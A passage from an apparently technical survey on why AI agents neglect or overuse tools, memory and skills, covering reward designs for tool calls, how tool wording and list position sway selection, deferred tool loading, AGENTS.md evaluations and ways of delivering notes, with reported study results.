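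Some developers already match tools to models. The harness in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives Anthropic and Qwen models one kind of editing tool and GPT models another. But none of these studies ran the experiment needed to test whether familiarity matters for memory, which would offer the same search function under a familiar and an unfamiliar interface, leave its use optional, and count both lookups and successes.

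### Rewarding useful calls and penalising excess ones

Ordinary rewards can teach both neglect and overuse, so researchers have tried rewarding tool use more directly. The simplest method is a bonus for correct answers that involved a tool. Kim and colleagues found that such bonuses kept their agent using its zoom tool but barely improved its accuracy. The agent did best when they instead encouraged varied attempts, although it still used the tool less and less.

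*LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for training search agents, adds 0.005 points per tool call to the reward for a correct answer, up to 0.15 points. A wrong answer earns no bonus, so an agent can't increase its reward by searching alone. But the bonus can still favour wasteful searching. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time with five calls earns 0.80 × 1.025 = 0.82 points on average. One that succeeds 75% of the time with 30 calls earns 0.75 × 1.15 = 0.86. LexiHorizon also penalises repetitive runs, which may limit such waste.

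Other methods penalise excess calls. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains small models with a reward that falls when they make more calls than the expected answer contains. This requires someone to specify the right number of calls for each training task. *LightSearcher* (2025) estimates that number by recording the fewest calls that have led to a good answer to the same question, and penalises any calls above it. If the model once guesses correctly without searching, the estimate could fall to zero, and even sensible searches on that question would then be penalised.

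*SAAS* (2026) explains that a uniform penalty on searches is risky because it discourages searching even when the model needs outside evidence. SAAS therefore estimates whether the model currently needs to search. It penalizes every search if the model doesn't need to, and only searches beyond the shortest successful attempt if it does.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes a way to reward the decision to use a tool or answer directly. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem use a tool and three of those succeed, while only one of the four direct answers does, a difference in success rates of 0.5. The method reduces this figure when there are few attempts of either kind, then adds the result to the credit for opening a tool call and subtracts it from the credit for opening a direct answer. If direct answers do better, the adjustment favors them instead. The method can't help once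 an agent has stopped trying the tool altogether, because there are no tool attempts to compare with the direct answers.

The method also keeps the average credit for tool calls on a problem from going negative, and has the model practise calls from its earlier successful attempts. With all these changes, Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy on six sets of reasoning problems rose by 3.61 percentage points, and the even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 4.61. Both are very small models by current standards. On a simulated shopping task, the smaller model's success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%.

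Early practice may have a lasting effect. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first rewarded a model for using image tools properly, then switched to rewarding only correct answers. After the switch, the model still made about three to five tool calls per question, compared with about one when trained without the first stage. In the first stage, rewarding every tool call led to many redundant calls, while rewarding only calls that affected the answer made the model overly cautious.

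### Training agents to save and search memory

Memory adds another difficulty because a saved note may not help until a later session. *Learning to Remember* (2026) addresses this by training the agent on linked sessions, where it writes notes in some and uses them to answer questions in others. The reward for a writing session is the average score on the later questions plus half the share of its tool calls that were valid. If 90% of the calls were valid and the later answers averaged 0.6, the reward would be 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05. This gives the agent a reason to save useful notes, but a large part of its reward comes from writing calls in the correct format.

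*TRUSTMEM* (2026) rewards each memory update as well as the later answers. A separate checker judges whether the update is trustworthy, and another term gives a higher reward for a compact store, so the agent can't do well just by copying everything into it.

In *All-in-One Memory*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to score four kinds of action from the full record of a run: searching, stopping, adding a note and skipping a search result. They averaged the scores within each kind before combining them, so that a large number of searches couldn't outweigh one bad decision to stop. On LoCoMo, their agent scored 61.0 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 58.7 for Mem-T, another trained system, and 43.7 for Mem0.

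These results, like the gains from training in *Critical-State RL*, show that training can improve how agents search and write notes. They are weaker evidence of whether an agent will think to look, because in Wang and colleagues' setup the agent's whole job is to gather information to answer a question about a stored history. A coding agent has to interrupt other work to consult its notes, often without any question that points to them.

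Rewards for memory use can also penalise useful memory operations when a run fails for other reasons. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) trains software that decides when to search or reorganise a memory store. The training rewards successful and efficient runs more, and discourages resource-intensive memory operations when runs fail. If an agent searches more on hard tasks, which it is also more likely to fail, the software could learn to search too little on those tasks.

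*Remember When It Matters* (2026) trains a second agent to remind the working agent, which is not itself retrained. The second agent checks the working agent's progress at regular intervals and decides whether to send a reminder or stay silent. The researchers first trained it to imitate good examples of these decisions, then used reinforcement learning to adjust it according to how its reminders affected the task. The working agent doesn't have to remember to look for the information, but it still has to act on the reminder.

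## How names, descriptions and placement affect what is chosen

An agent can't inspect the program behind a tool, so it has to apply any habits it has from training to the text that describes the tool. Its choice can therefore depend on how that text is worded, where it appears and which other tools are available. Developers can change all three without retraining the model.

### What the model sees

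A tool for sending email might have the name send_email, the description "Send a new email." and three parameters called to, subject and body. If the tool comes from an MCP server, the harness usually puts the server's name in front of the tool's name. The model uses the parameters to fill in a call, but it also sees them before it chooses a tool.

Tools that do the same job can take quite different parameters. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined records of 367,174 MCP tools. The 169 records named send_email used 78 different sets of parameters. Some called the recipient "to" and others "recipient_id".

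The tools also appear in some order, and the list can be very long. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five common servers with 58 tools in total. Their definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything.

### Choosing between tools that do the same job

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, October 2025) tested how models choose between interchangeable tools. It used ten groups of five tools, such as five weather services, and 100 requests per group that any of the five could handle. Each model received every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once. A model with no preferences would choose each tool 20% of the time.

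They measured bias as half the sum of the gaps between each tool's share and an equal share:

½ × Σ |*Pᵢ* − 1/*K*|

where *Pᵢ* is the share of choices that went to tool *i* and *K* is the number of tools. If one tool gets 60% of the choices and the other four get 10% each, the result is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to make the shares equal. The seven models they compared averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. The same measure applied to positions in the list gave 0.17 to 0.50, and position mattered more when no tool in the group was a clear favourite.

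Blankenstein and colleagues then compared each tool's share with seven of its features, including its age, its number of parameters and the length of its text. Similarity between the request and the tool's description was the strongest predictor, but its correlation with share was modest, at 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Of the 21 correlations they list for these three models, only two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Together, the seven features explained less than 40% of the variation in share.

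Altering the text gives stronger evidence. When the researchers replaced all the tool and parameter descriptions with random text, about 45% of Gemini's choices moved to a different tool. Scrambling only the favourite tool's description moved 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved 34%. The swap reversed the two tools' popularity in one group but made almost no difference in another. Changes to names had smaller and less predictable effects than changes to descriptions.

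Removing the meaningful text also made the choices more uneven, so some of the preferences must come from something other than a sensible reading of the descriptions.

One possible source is training. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of articles, guides and notes about a single language-identification tool. The model chose the tool in 0.6% of runs before the extra training, 12.2% after a third of it and 12.8% by the end. This tests familiarity more directly than Letta's comparison of file tools with Mem0, although it covers only one small model and one tool. The researchers did not train a comparison model on neutral text, so some of the rise may come from the extra training itself rather than its content. The tool also stayed well below the 20% it would get if all the tools were chosen equally often, so exposure was only part of the explanation.

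### Changing one part of a definition at a time

In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested newer models on five jobs, such as sending an email or placing an order. For each job, they varied a tool's server name, tool name, description and parameters one at a time. They compared common names and parameters with rarer ones, and a brief description of the tool's function with a fuller one that also explained the parameters.

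They analysed the results with a conditional logit model, a standard way of estimating what attracts people to one option over another:

Pr(tool *i*) = exp(*βxᵢ* + *γᵢ*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*βxⱼ* + *γⱼ*)

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if tool *i* has the common form or the fuller description, and 0 otherwise. *β* measures how strongly that feature increases the model's tendency to choose a tool, and *γᵢ* measures the effect of position *i* in the list. Estimating both together keeps a preference for the top of the list from being mistaken for a preference for certain wording.

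Suppose GPT-5.4 mini has three email tools to choose from, and only one has the common parameters. The estimate of *β* for this case is 4.13. If we ignore position, that tool's expected share of choices is exp(4.13) ÷ (exp(4.13) + 1 + 1), or about 97%, compared with 33% if parameters made no difference.

| What differed between the tools | Estimates clearly different from zero, all jobs and models | *β* for GPT-5.4 mini, email | Expected share with three tools |
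|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 of 28 | 4.13 | 97% |
| Description | 21 of 30 | 1.37 | 66% |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 2.39 | 85% |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | 1.98 | 78% |

Names affected GPT-5.4 mini's choices more on the email job than they usually did elsewhere. Across jobs and models, parameters had the largest and most consistent effect.

This seems to contradict *BiasBusters*, where changes to parameters mattered least, but both results can be right. *BiasBusters* scrambled only the parameters' descriptions, while Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and grouping. The two studies also used different models.

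Models generally preferred tools with separate fields to tools that combined them in one. When asked to report a software issue, each of the five models chose a tool with separate fields for the owner, repository, title and text over one that took a single dictionary in at least 93% of trials. Models preferred separate owner and repository fields less strongly when the user wrote the two as one path, and Qwen3.7-Plus preferred the single field in that case.

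Changing one word in a tool's definition could greatly affect how often the tool was chosen. When two email tools were otherwise identical, renaming one tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut its share of selections to 1–10%. Renaming the field "receiver" left the share at 35–51%, although that word never appeared in the requests. The name "recipient_id" probably did worse because it suggests an account number, whereas the user had supplied an email address. When the researchers gave the fields of both tools the same explanations, the preference for "to" almost disappeared.

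On the email job, a fuller description made GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek more likely to choose a tool when most of the other tools had brief descriptions, but not when most had full ones.

### What carries over to neglect

Choosing between two equally good weather services is a different problem from neglecting tools. The models in these studies had little reason to go without a tool. In Li and colleagues' experiments, trials with a failed request or no tool call made up at most 1.3% of any set. A description that makes an agent choose one tool over four others may not make it more likely to use a tool at all.

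One of Li and colleagues' tests comes closer to neglect. The user asked to copy a second person into an email, and only one of two tools had a field for this. All five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when it also named a parameter "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53–67% of trials. In the rest, they chose the other tool, which couldn't do what the user had asked. A misleading parameter name can therefore cause neglect, at least in models that, like these, answer without extended reasoning.

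The same effect seems likely when the alternative is to use no tool. Before calling a tool, an agent can judge whether it will help only from its definition, so a vague or misleading definition should lower the agent's estimate of that chance. A coding agent can also do almost anything from the command line, so it may use that instead of a confusing specialised tool. Lee and colleagues' planned trials should provide better evidence, because their agents can choose not to use the skill whose description varies.

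Developers may not notice the problem without such tests. When an agent fails to match a request to a skill's description, the user may never learn that the skill existed (*@skills*, 2026).

### Position in the list

Position matters most when the model has little else to go on. When Li and colleagues offered two order-placing tools that differed only in name, all five models chose the first in at least 92% of trials. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), OpenAI's models and DeepSeek also chose the first of two neutral listings in 80–97% of trials, but Claude chose it in only 21%. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the first tool in Li and colleagues' tests, so even one company's models may not have a consistent preference.

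The effect is usually much smaller when only one tool is correct. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) put the correct tool either first or tenth in a list of ten, for 2,795 requests.

| Accuracy | Correct tool first | Correct tool tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78% | 80% |
| Liquid d1 | 69% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 80% | 67% |

Only GPT-6 Luna Decisions did worse when the correct tool was at the end of the list, but its drop of 13 percentage points is large enough to matter in practice. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), instruction-tuned models with at least four billion parameters almost always chose the correct tool from a list of 15, wherever it appeared. A developer can check whether order affects a particular model by shuffling the list and repeating the same tasks.

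### The length of the list

Anthropic's current documentation page *Tool search tool* warns that Claude becomes less accurate at choosing tools when it has more than 30 to 50 of them. The page gives no figures for individual models. Anthropic's engineers say that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel.

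Similarity between tools may matter more than their number. *SPRING-5* (2026) found that faulty documentation for a tool caused agents the same amount of extra work whether the tool came alone, with four others or with nine. A correct specification eliminated at least 97% of that work in every case. The tools were deliberately unlike one another, so choosing between them was easy. Blankenstein and colleagues also found, in one group of sentiment-analysis tools, that bias depended more on which tools were in the list than on how many.

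These lists are short compared with the largest catalogues. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model selected tools less accurately as the library grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tools, whichever search method it used. *@skills* describes the effect of installing more skills as an open question.

### Three places to put a definition

Harnesses differ in how much they show the agent at the start.

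| Placement | What the agent sees at first | What it has to do before calling the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Every definition in context | Full definitions of all tools | Choose a tool |
| Short index | Names, usually with brief descriptions | Choose an entry and load the rest |
| Search | A search tool and perhaps a few common tools | Decide to search, write a query and choose from the results |

Loading every tool definition at the start gives an agent the fewest chances to miss a tool, but it uses the most context. OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), originally loaded every external tool definition, which took up as much as 40% of the context before the user's first message. It now loads none until the agent searches for tools.

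Many harnesses have made similar changes. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code loads only a core subset of its 43 tools at first. Codex holds back tools from MCP servers by default. Hermes holds back MCP and plugin tools only when their definitions would fill more than 10% of the context. It then replaces them with three general tools for searching, reading definitions and making calls.

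This is called deferred loading. In Anthropic's version, the developer sends every tool definition to the interface but marks some as deferred. The model doesn't see these at first but can search for them. If a user asks about the weather, for example, it might search for "weather". The software checks tool names, descriptions, parameter names and parameter descriptions, and returns up to five matches by default. Their full definitions then enter the context, and the model can use those tools for the rest of the conversation.

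Anthropic tested this on large tool libraries. Accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The smaller gain for the newer model may mean it handled a long list better. Both models are now old, and Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks.

OpenAI found no such gain in accuracy when it ran GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks from *MCP-Atlas* with 36 servers connected. According to VentureBeat, tool search reduced token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged, so the long list of tools seems to have used up context without making the model choose worse. OpenAI's method also differs from pure search in that the model starts with a lightweight list of the tools and fetches definitions when it needs them, according to *GPT-5.4 deep dive*, a post on the company's developer forum.

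Neither company reports how often the model failed to search for a tool it needed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives some idea by comparing the tools agents found and called with a reference solution for each task. Agents had to search a catalogue of 511 tools by keyword. The three strongest models found 87–88% of the tools in the reference solutions and called 81–83%, so they missed about one tool in eight when searching and found but did not call a smaller share. A weaker model, GLM 4.6V, found only 70%. Some of the missed tools may have been unnecessary.

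An agent that searches and gets poor results hasn't neglected the tool. *SING* (2026) separates failed runs in which the agent didn't express what it needed from those in which a good query didn't return a suitable tool. With MCP-Zero, an existing search method, poor search results caused 84 failures when discovery was restricted and 156 when it was global. SING, which organises tools by the intentions they serve, reduced these to 64 and 91.

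The wording of a tool's definition also matters more with search, because the search software has to match the definition before the agent can judge it. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) acknowledges that its system may consistently miss poorly described tools and has no way to detect this.

A short index reduces this risk because the agent can at least see that a tool exists, but the index can grow too long to be useful. *TaReD* (2026) tested agents with a library of 457 tools. Agents completed 52.0% of tasks with a short description of every tool in the context, 58.7% when they started with a subset and could look for more, and 69.3% when they worked from a hierarchy of capabilities. The percentages are consistent with a test of 150 tasks, in which case the gap between the first two could be chance. The hierarchy also guided how agents divided up their work,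 so its advantage may not come entirely from finding tools.

Agents don't always use an index they can see, either. In Gao and colleagues' smart-contract audits, every agent saw the names and descriptions of 83 skills, but three of the seven harness-model combinations tested never opened a skill.

Developers can mix the three placements. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded, deferring the rest, and adding a line to the system prompt saying what kinds of tools the agent can search for. That line works as a very short index and gives the agent a reason to search.

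### Vercel's test of an index that is always in view

The best-known evidence for an always-visible index is Vercel's January 2026 evaluation, which covered features new in Next.js 16, such as the "use cache" directive. Agents passed every test when AGENTS.md contained an index of the documentation. They passed 79% when told to use a documentation skill, and 53% with either an optional skill or no documentation.

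The index listed the documentation files and where to find them. It was 8 kilobytes, compressed from about 40 with no loss in the pass rate. Vercel suggests that it worked partly because the agent had no decision to make, although the agent still had to open the files. The index showed the agent what information was available, which is more than the name and description of a single skill can do.

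This is a vendor's test of documentation for its own product. The result did go against Vercel's expectations, because its developers had assumed that skills would work best, but the test leaves several things uncontrolled:

- **The instruction.** Vercel didn't report a test of the index without its added line about preferring the documentation to trained knowledge, or of the skill with that line.
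- **The agent.** Vercel doesn't name the model or harness. The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* notes that a chart of the results labels the index "Claude.md", which suggests Claude Code.
- **The tests.** Vercel rebuilt its test suite partway through, because the original had ambiguous prompts and covered features that models already knew. Before describing this change, it reports that agents left the optional skill unopened in 56% of cases. If that figure comes from the original suite, some of the agents may have been right to skip the skill.
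- **The repeats.** Vercel says that it used retries to rule out variation between runs, but not how it counted them.

If there were 19 tests, as the percentages suggest, the agent passed four more with the index than with the explicit instruction. A difference that consistent would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the result doesn't clearly show that an index is better than an instruction to use the skill. The index's nine-test improvement over no documentation is much harder to attribute to chance.

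Vercel also suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because on one part of the evaluation it scored 63% without documentation and 58% with the optional skill, a difference of one test out of 19.

### Academic tests of AGENTS.md files

Independent researchers found much less benefit from putting project information in AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 software projects whose developers had written such files. They also tested model-generated files on these tasks and on 300 others from better-known projects.

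Files written by developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, while generated files lowered it by 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the others. All of these differences could be chance. But generated files made the agents 20–23% more expensive to run, and developers' files made them up to 19% more expensive. Many files included an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, took extra steps to find and reread the file although its text was already in the context.

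The files did change which tools agents used. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For project-specific tools, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Part of this difference may be because developers mention uv in projects that rely on it, but agents also used uv and project-specific tools more often with a file than without one on the same tasks.

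Naming a tool can therefore make an agent much more likely to use it, even if the tool doesn't raise the success rate. That may be enough for an operator who needs agents to use an approved tool for reasons the tests don't measure.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared placements more directly. Claude Code did 15 tasks and Codex did 17, three times under each of three conditions: with no file, with the full AGENTS.md in every prompt, or with a set of pages about the project and a hint to consult them.

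| Tasks passed | No file | Always in the prompt | Read on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The experiment was so small that it would have missed a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. For two of the three projects, the on-demand pages also contained much more material than AGENTS.md, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

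Khatri examined the failures and found that in runs that came close to passing, the agents typically made an engineering mistake or chose the wrong design, which no fact in the file would have fixed. Vercel's results don't conflict with Khatri's, because Vercel selected tests that required information the models lacked. An index can raise success only if it leads the agent to something it needs and wouldn't otherwise find.

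An AGENTS.md file can still save time. One project's file contained a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt with no file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt and 1.67 times with pages to read on demand. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and it comes from a handful of tasks.

### A poor description rewritten

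Anthropic's example of a bad tool definition is query_db_orders, described only as "Execute order query". The version below builds on the better name and description that Anthropic suggests. Its parameters and its advice on when to use the tool are invented to illustrate the findings above.

| Part | Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | query_db_orders | search_customer_orders | A user asks about a customer's orders, not a database, so the new name is easier to match to a request. |
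| Function | "Execute order query" | "Searches customer orders by date, status or amount. Returns items, delivery details and payments." | The agent can tell what it would learn from a call, and search software has more words to match. |
| When to use it | Missing | "Use when a request concerns an existing order, including a late delivery or a refund." | A customer with a late parcel may never use the word "order". |
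| Limits | Missing | "Cannot change an order. Use update_customer_order for that." | This separates the tool from a similar one and discourages calls that can't help. |
| Parameters | One dictionary called params | Separate fields called customer_email, start_date, end_date and status | Models usually prefer separate fields, and these match details that a user is likely to give. |
| Parameter descriptions | Missing | For customer_email, "The email address on the customer's account" | An explanation can prevent a misunderstanding like the one that "recipient_id" caused. |

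The line on when to use the tool follows *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), which recommends stating what a skill does and when it applies, using words that a relevant task would contain. Its example of a poor description is "Handles releases". The improved version mentions drafting release notes, updating a changelog and summarising what changed between versions.

Of these changes, those to tool descriptions and parameter names have the strongest experimental support, though mostly from experiments on choosing between equivalent tools. The line about late deliveries and refunds targets neglect most directly, but none of these experiments isolated the effect of such a line. The line could also lead the agent to search a customer's orders when someone only wants to know the refund policy.

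## How to choose a remedy and test it for overuse

A remedy has to address the specific reason the agent neglects a resource. An instruction to read a file is useless if the harness never shows the agent that the file exists, and loading the file automatically won't help an agent that already reads it but disregards it. Most remedies that increase useful lookups also increase needless ones, so a developer has to measure both.

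| Where the agent loses the resource | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| It can't see that the resource exists | Correct the file name or settings, or keep an index in view, as Vercel did | Context space on every task |
| It doesn't look when a task begins | A standing instruction to look first | At least one extra call per task |
| It doesn't look, and a few notes apply to most tasks | Automatic delivery at the start | Tokens for all the notes, relevant or not |
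| It doesn't realise partway through that a note applies | Delivery triggered by an event, such as opening a file | Someone has to define the trigger |
| Its needs change as the work goes on | A prompt to reassess at each subtask | Extra reasoning before each action |
| It sometimes skips a step that the operator can't do without | A required call | A call and a delay every time |
| It reads a rule and breaks it | Software that enforces the rule, or further training | Engineering work, or access to the model's weights |

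### An instruction to look first

When a developer enables Anthropic's memory tool, the interface adds an instruction to the system prompt. It begins with "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE". The model must then check for earlier progress, record its own progress as it works, and assume that it could lose its context at any moment. Saha takes this as a sign that Anthropic doesn't expect models to consult their memory without being told to.

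The instruction means the model doesn't need to guess whether the store holds anything useful. If the store is empty, the file list is a line or two long, so checking it needlessly uses few tokens. Opening files just in case uses more, because Anthropic's tool shows up to 16,000 characters of a text file at once, or roughly 4,000 tokens.

The instruction mainly helps at the start of a task. In the customer service example, it wouldn't remind the agent of the refund policies later on. The agent may also not follow it, since the instructions in Saha's workspace didn't get the agent to look in its seeded store. Anthropic's wording may work better because it specifies one action and when to take it, but no experiment has compared the two.

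### Delivering notes at the start

The harness can also put the notes in the agent's context automatically. *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026) comp
ares several ways of doing this. The Daedalus system builds a set of notes by having an agent practise on tasks that another agent invents. When the practising agent fails, a model writes advice. The system keeps the advice only if the agent then succeeds three times in a row with that advice in its context. After 90 practice sessions, a model merges the accepted advice into one shorter set.

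In October 2026, Edy and colleagues reported results for GPT-5.4 mini on 168 AppWorld tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Delivery | Tasks completed | Cost per run of 168 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 44.3% | $3.20 |
| Five random notes on every turn | 51.7% | $4.10 |
| Five notes on every turn, chosen by keyword search | 52.0% | $3.80 |
| Five notes on every turn, chosen by similarity search | 54.3% | $3.70 |
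| The whole merged set on every turn | 51.5% | $3.50 |
| The whole set at the start, before merging | 49.5% | $4.90 |
| The whole merged set at the start | 60.2% | $3.20 |

Giving the agent the merged set of notes just once worked best, and the run cost no more than one without notes because the agent needed fewer turns. Searching for notes on every turn did little better than choosing them at random. Edy and colleagues suggest that the most useful advice often doesn't resemble the step the agent is working on, which is also why similarity search missed many reminders in *TriggerBench*.

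The same merged set did almost nine points worse when the agent received it on every turn, and the reason is less clear. Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the agent scored 58.2% when it received 30 notes per turn, chosen by keyword.

The notes also have to be good. Advice drawn from exploring AppWorld without attempting tasks reduced success from the no-notes result to 36–39%. When Edy and colleagues continued past 90 practice sessions, the set of notes grew but success fell to 53.7%. On a benchmark of business workflows, another memory method, ReasoningBank, reduced success from 31.7% to 19.1%. Automatic delivery therefore suits a small, tested set of notes that applies to most tasks. Building such a set can be expensive. The 90 sessions cost about $110, as much as running the agent on roughly 5,800 AppWorld tasks.

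### Delivering a note when something happens

*Ask Only When Needed* (2026) points out that notes provided at the start can't adapt to changes during the task. Searching at every step adds repetition and crowds the context. Event-triggered delivery avoids both problems if someone can specify in advance when a note will matter.

In Saha's system, each note can carry its own conditions for when it appears, which can include a file path, a named piece of code, a similarity score, a time, or an event such as an edit or a compaction. The harness runs a small program at set moments, such as just before a tool call, that checks these conditions without calling the model. The program shows each note once and can show it again after a compaction. If the file has changed since the agent wrote the note, the program adds a warning that the note may be out of date.

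This adds little to the context. In one run, the software checked 241 requests to the model and added notes to five of them. In two other runs, it made 75 checks and never showed a note at the wrong moment. But those two runs involved the same task, and a file path is an unusually clear trigger. It would be much harder to write a condition that connects a picnic with an allergy.

As a rule of thumb, *Memory in the Loop* (2026) considers the interval between lookups too long if a mistake can arise within it. It describes a store that runs inside the agent's process and answers in about a tenth of a millisecond, so software can check it at every step. But the Daedalus results suggest that adding text at every step can lower success even when the lookup is fast. It is safer to check often but show the agent a note only when the note's conditions are met.

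A failed attempt can also trigger the delivery of memory. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B attempt 231 browser tasks without memory and retry with a helpful note only if it failed. The model completed 53.7% of the tasks this way, compared with 22.5% without memory and 53.2% when it always had the note. On 77 website tasks selected because memory affected their outcome, it completed 50.6% under the retry policy and 41.6% when memory was always provided. Retrying without a note added only two or three points, so most of the gain came from the notes.

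This policy keeps misleading notes from interfering with tasks the agent can already do. It requires a reliable sign of failure and a second attempt at every failed task. In the browser test, the agent failed more than three-quarters of the tasks on the first attempt. The policy is unsuitable if the first attempt might send a payment or delete a file.

### Reassessing needs at each subtask

Sometimes nobody can define a trigger because the need depends on how the agent divides up the work. For example, a request for a report doesn't mention that the agent will have to extract text from PDF files. To address this, Liu, Yang and colleagues presented SkillDreamer in *Imagine Before Acting* (September 2026).

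Before the task starts, a model lists up to five abilities that the work will require and writes an imaginary skill for each. The software uses these imaginary skills and the original request to find five real skills in a library of 34,396. Before each action, the agent must state which ability the current subtask requires and decide whether one of the five skills provides it. The harness repeats this instruction every five actions because the agent may pay less attention to it as the context grows.

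The researchers tested SkillDreamer on the 84 tasks from *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. The loading rate is the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one available skill.

| Loading rate / tasks passed | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | – / 46.8% | – / 27.5% |
| Skills found by searching with the request | 92.9% / 48.1% | 51.2% / 37.1% |
| SkillDreamer's search without reassessment | 95.2% / 49.7% | 54.8% / 38.5% |
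| SkillDreamer's search with reassessment | 96.4% / 50.6% | 77.4% / 41.4% |
| The imaginary skills themselves | 90.5% / 42.9% | 78.6% / 25.8% |
| The correct skills, supplied directly | 97.6% / 59.0% | 72.6% / 46.3% |

Reassessment made DeepSeek much more likely to open a skill, but its pass rate rose by only 2.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 84 tasks. GPT-5.5 already opened skills in nearly every run, so there was little neglect for the prompt to correct.

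The last two rows show why the loading rate is a poor target. DeepSeek opened the imaginary skills more often than the correct ones, yet it did slightly worse with them than with no skills. The loading rate counts any skill the agent opens, including one that doesn't help. Better skills in the list would have helped both models much more than opening skills more often.

*Enabling Timely Guidance before Skill Retrieval* (2026) proposes drawing short "warm tips" from the skills and keeping them in the agent's context. This is a compromise between loading whole skills and waiting for the agent to open them. The agent sees a skill's most important warnings even if it never opens the full text.

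### Requiring a call

If the operator can't accept any missed lookups, the harness can require the agent to make the lookup. If the model doesn't support forced tool calls, the harness can block an action until the log shows that the agent has opened the right resource. For instance, it could run PagerDuty's log check during the task and block the first edit until the agent has called a standards skill.

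Requiring a call guarantees only that the text enters the context. Kimi K2.5 did no better when it had to load every skill, and an agent can open a refund policy and still pay the wrong amount. If software can test a rule, such as a maximum refund, it is safer to enforce that rule in the payment tool.

### Following memory into failure

An unnecessary lookup wastes a few hundred tokens if the agent recognises that the result is irrelevant, but does more damage if the agent follows the result. The November 2026 study *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model compared each failed run with a successful one.

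| What the agent did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Followed a note that was wrong | 70 |
| Applied a correct note where it didn't hold | 41 |
| Misused a correct note | 45 |
| Followed one note when the store held a better one | 28 |
| Nothing that the judge could link to memory | 171 |

The first four rows account for 52% of the failures. In one case, according to a note, a household task involving a lamp was complete once an object was next to the lit lamp. The record the note came from contradicted this, but the agent had only the note, so it stopped too early.

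The 52% is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often memory causes one. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it usually solved. With their system, WikiTrace, it failed 4.5% of them. WikiTrace links every note to the record of the run behind it and encourages the agent to check that record when a note is vague, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. Compared with giving the agent the same notes without the links, WikiTrace raised the average score by 3.2 points and made each task 17% more expensive.

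*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured memory's benefits and harms separately. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first worked through earlier tasks from a software project while a memory system recorded notes, and then attempted a new task. A "rescue" is a new task that the agent completed with memory but failed without it, and a "harm" is the reverse. The table shows averages across five memory systems.

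| Rescue rate / harm rate | Notes from related tasks | Notes from related and unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 133 tasks that the agent usually failed | 11.7% / 7.1% | 11.5% / 8.0% |
| 50 tasks that the agent usually solved | 3.4% / 2.5% | 3.2% / 3.7% |

Adding notes from unrelated tasks barely reduced the rescues but seemed to increase the harms. On tasks the agent could usually solve, the harms then outnumbered the rescues. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Some rescues and harms would also occur without memory, because the agent's results vary between runs.

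The researchers therefore also read failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory. They found 115 in which a note had visibly shaped the mistake. Most often, the agent applied an earlier fix to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, in many cases after finding the right file.

### Preferences that change how an agent uses a tool

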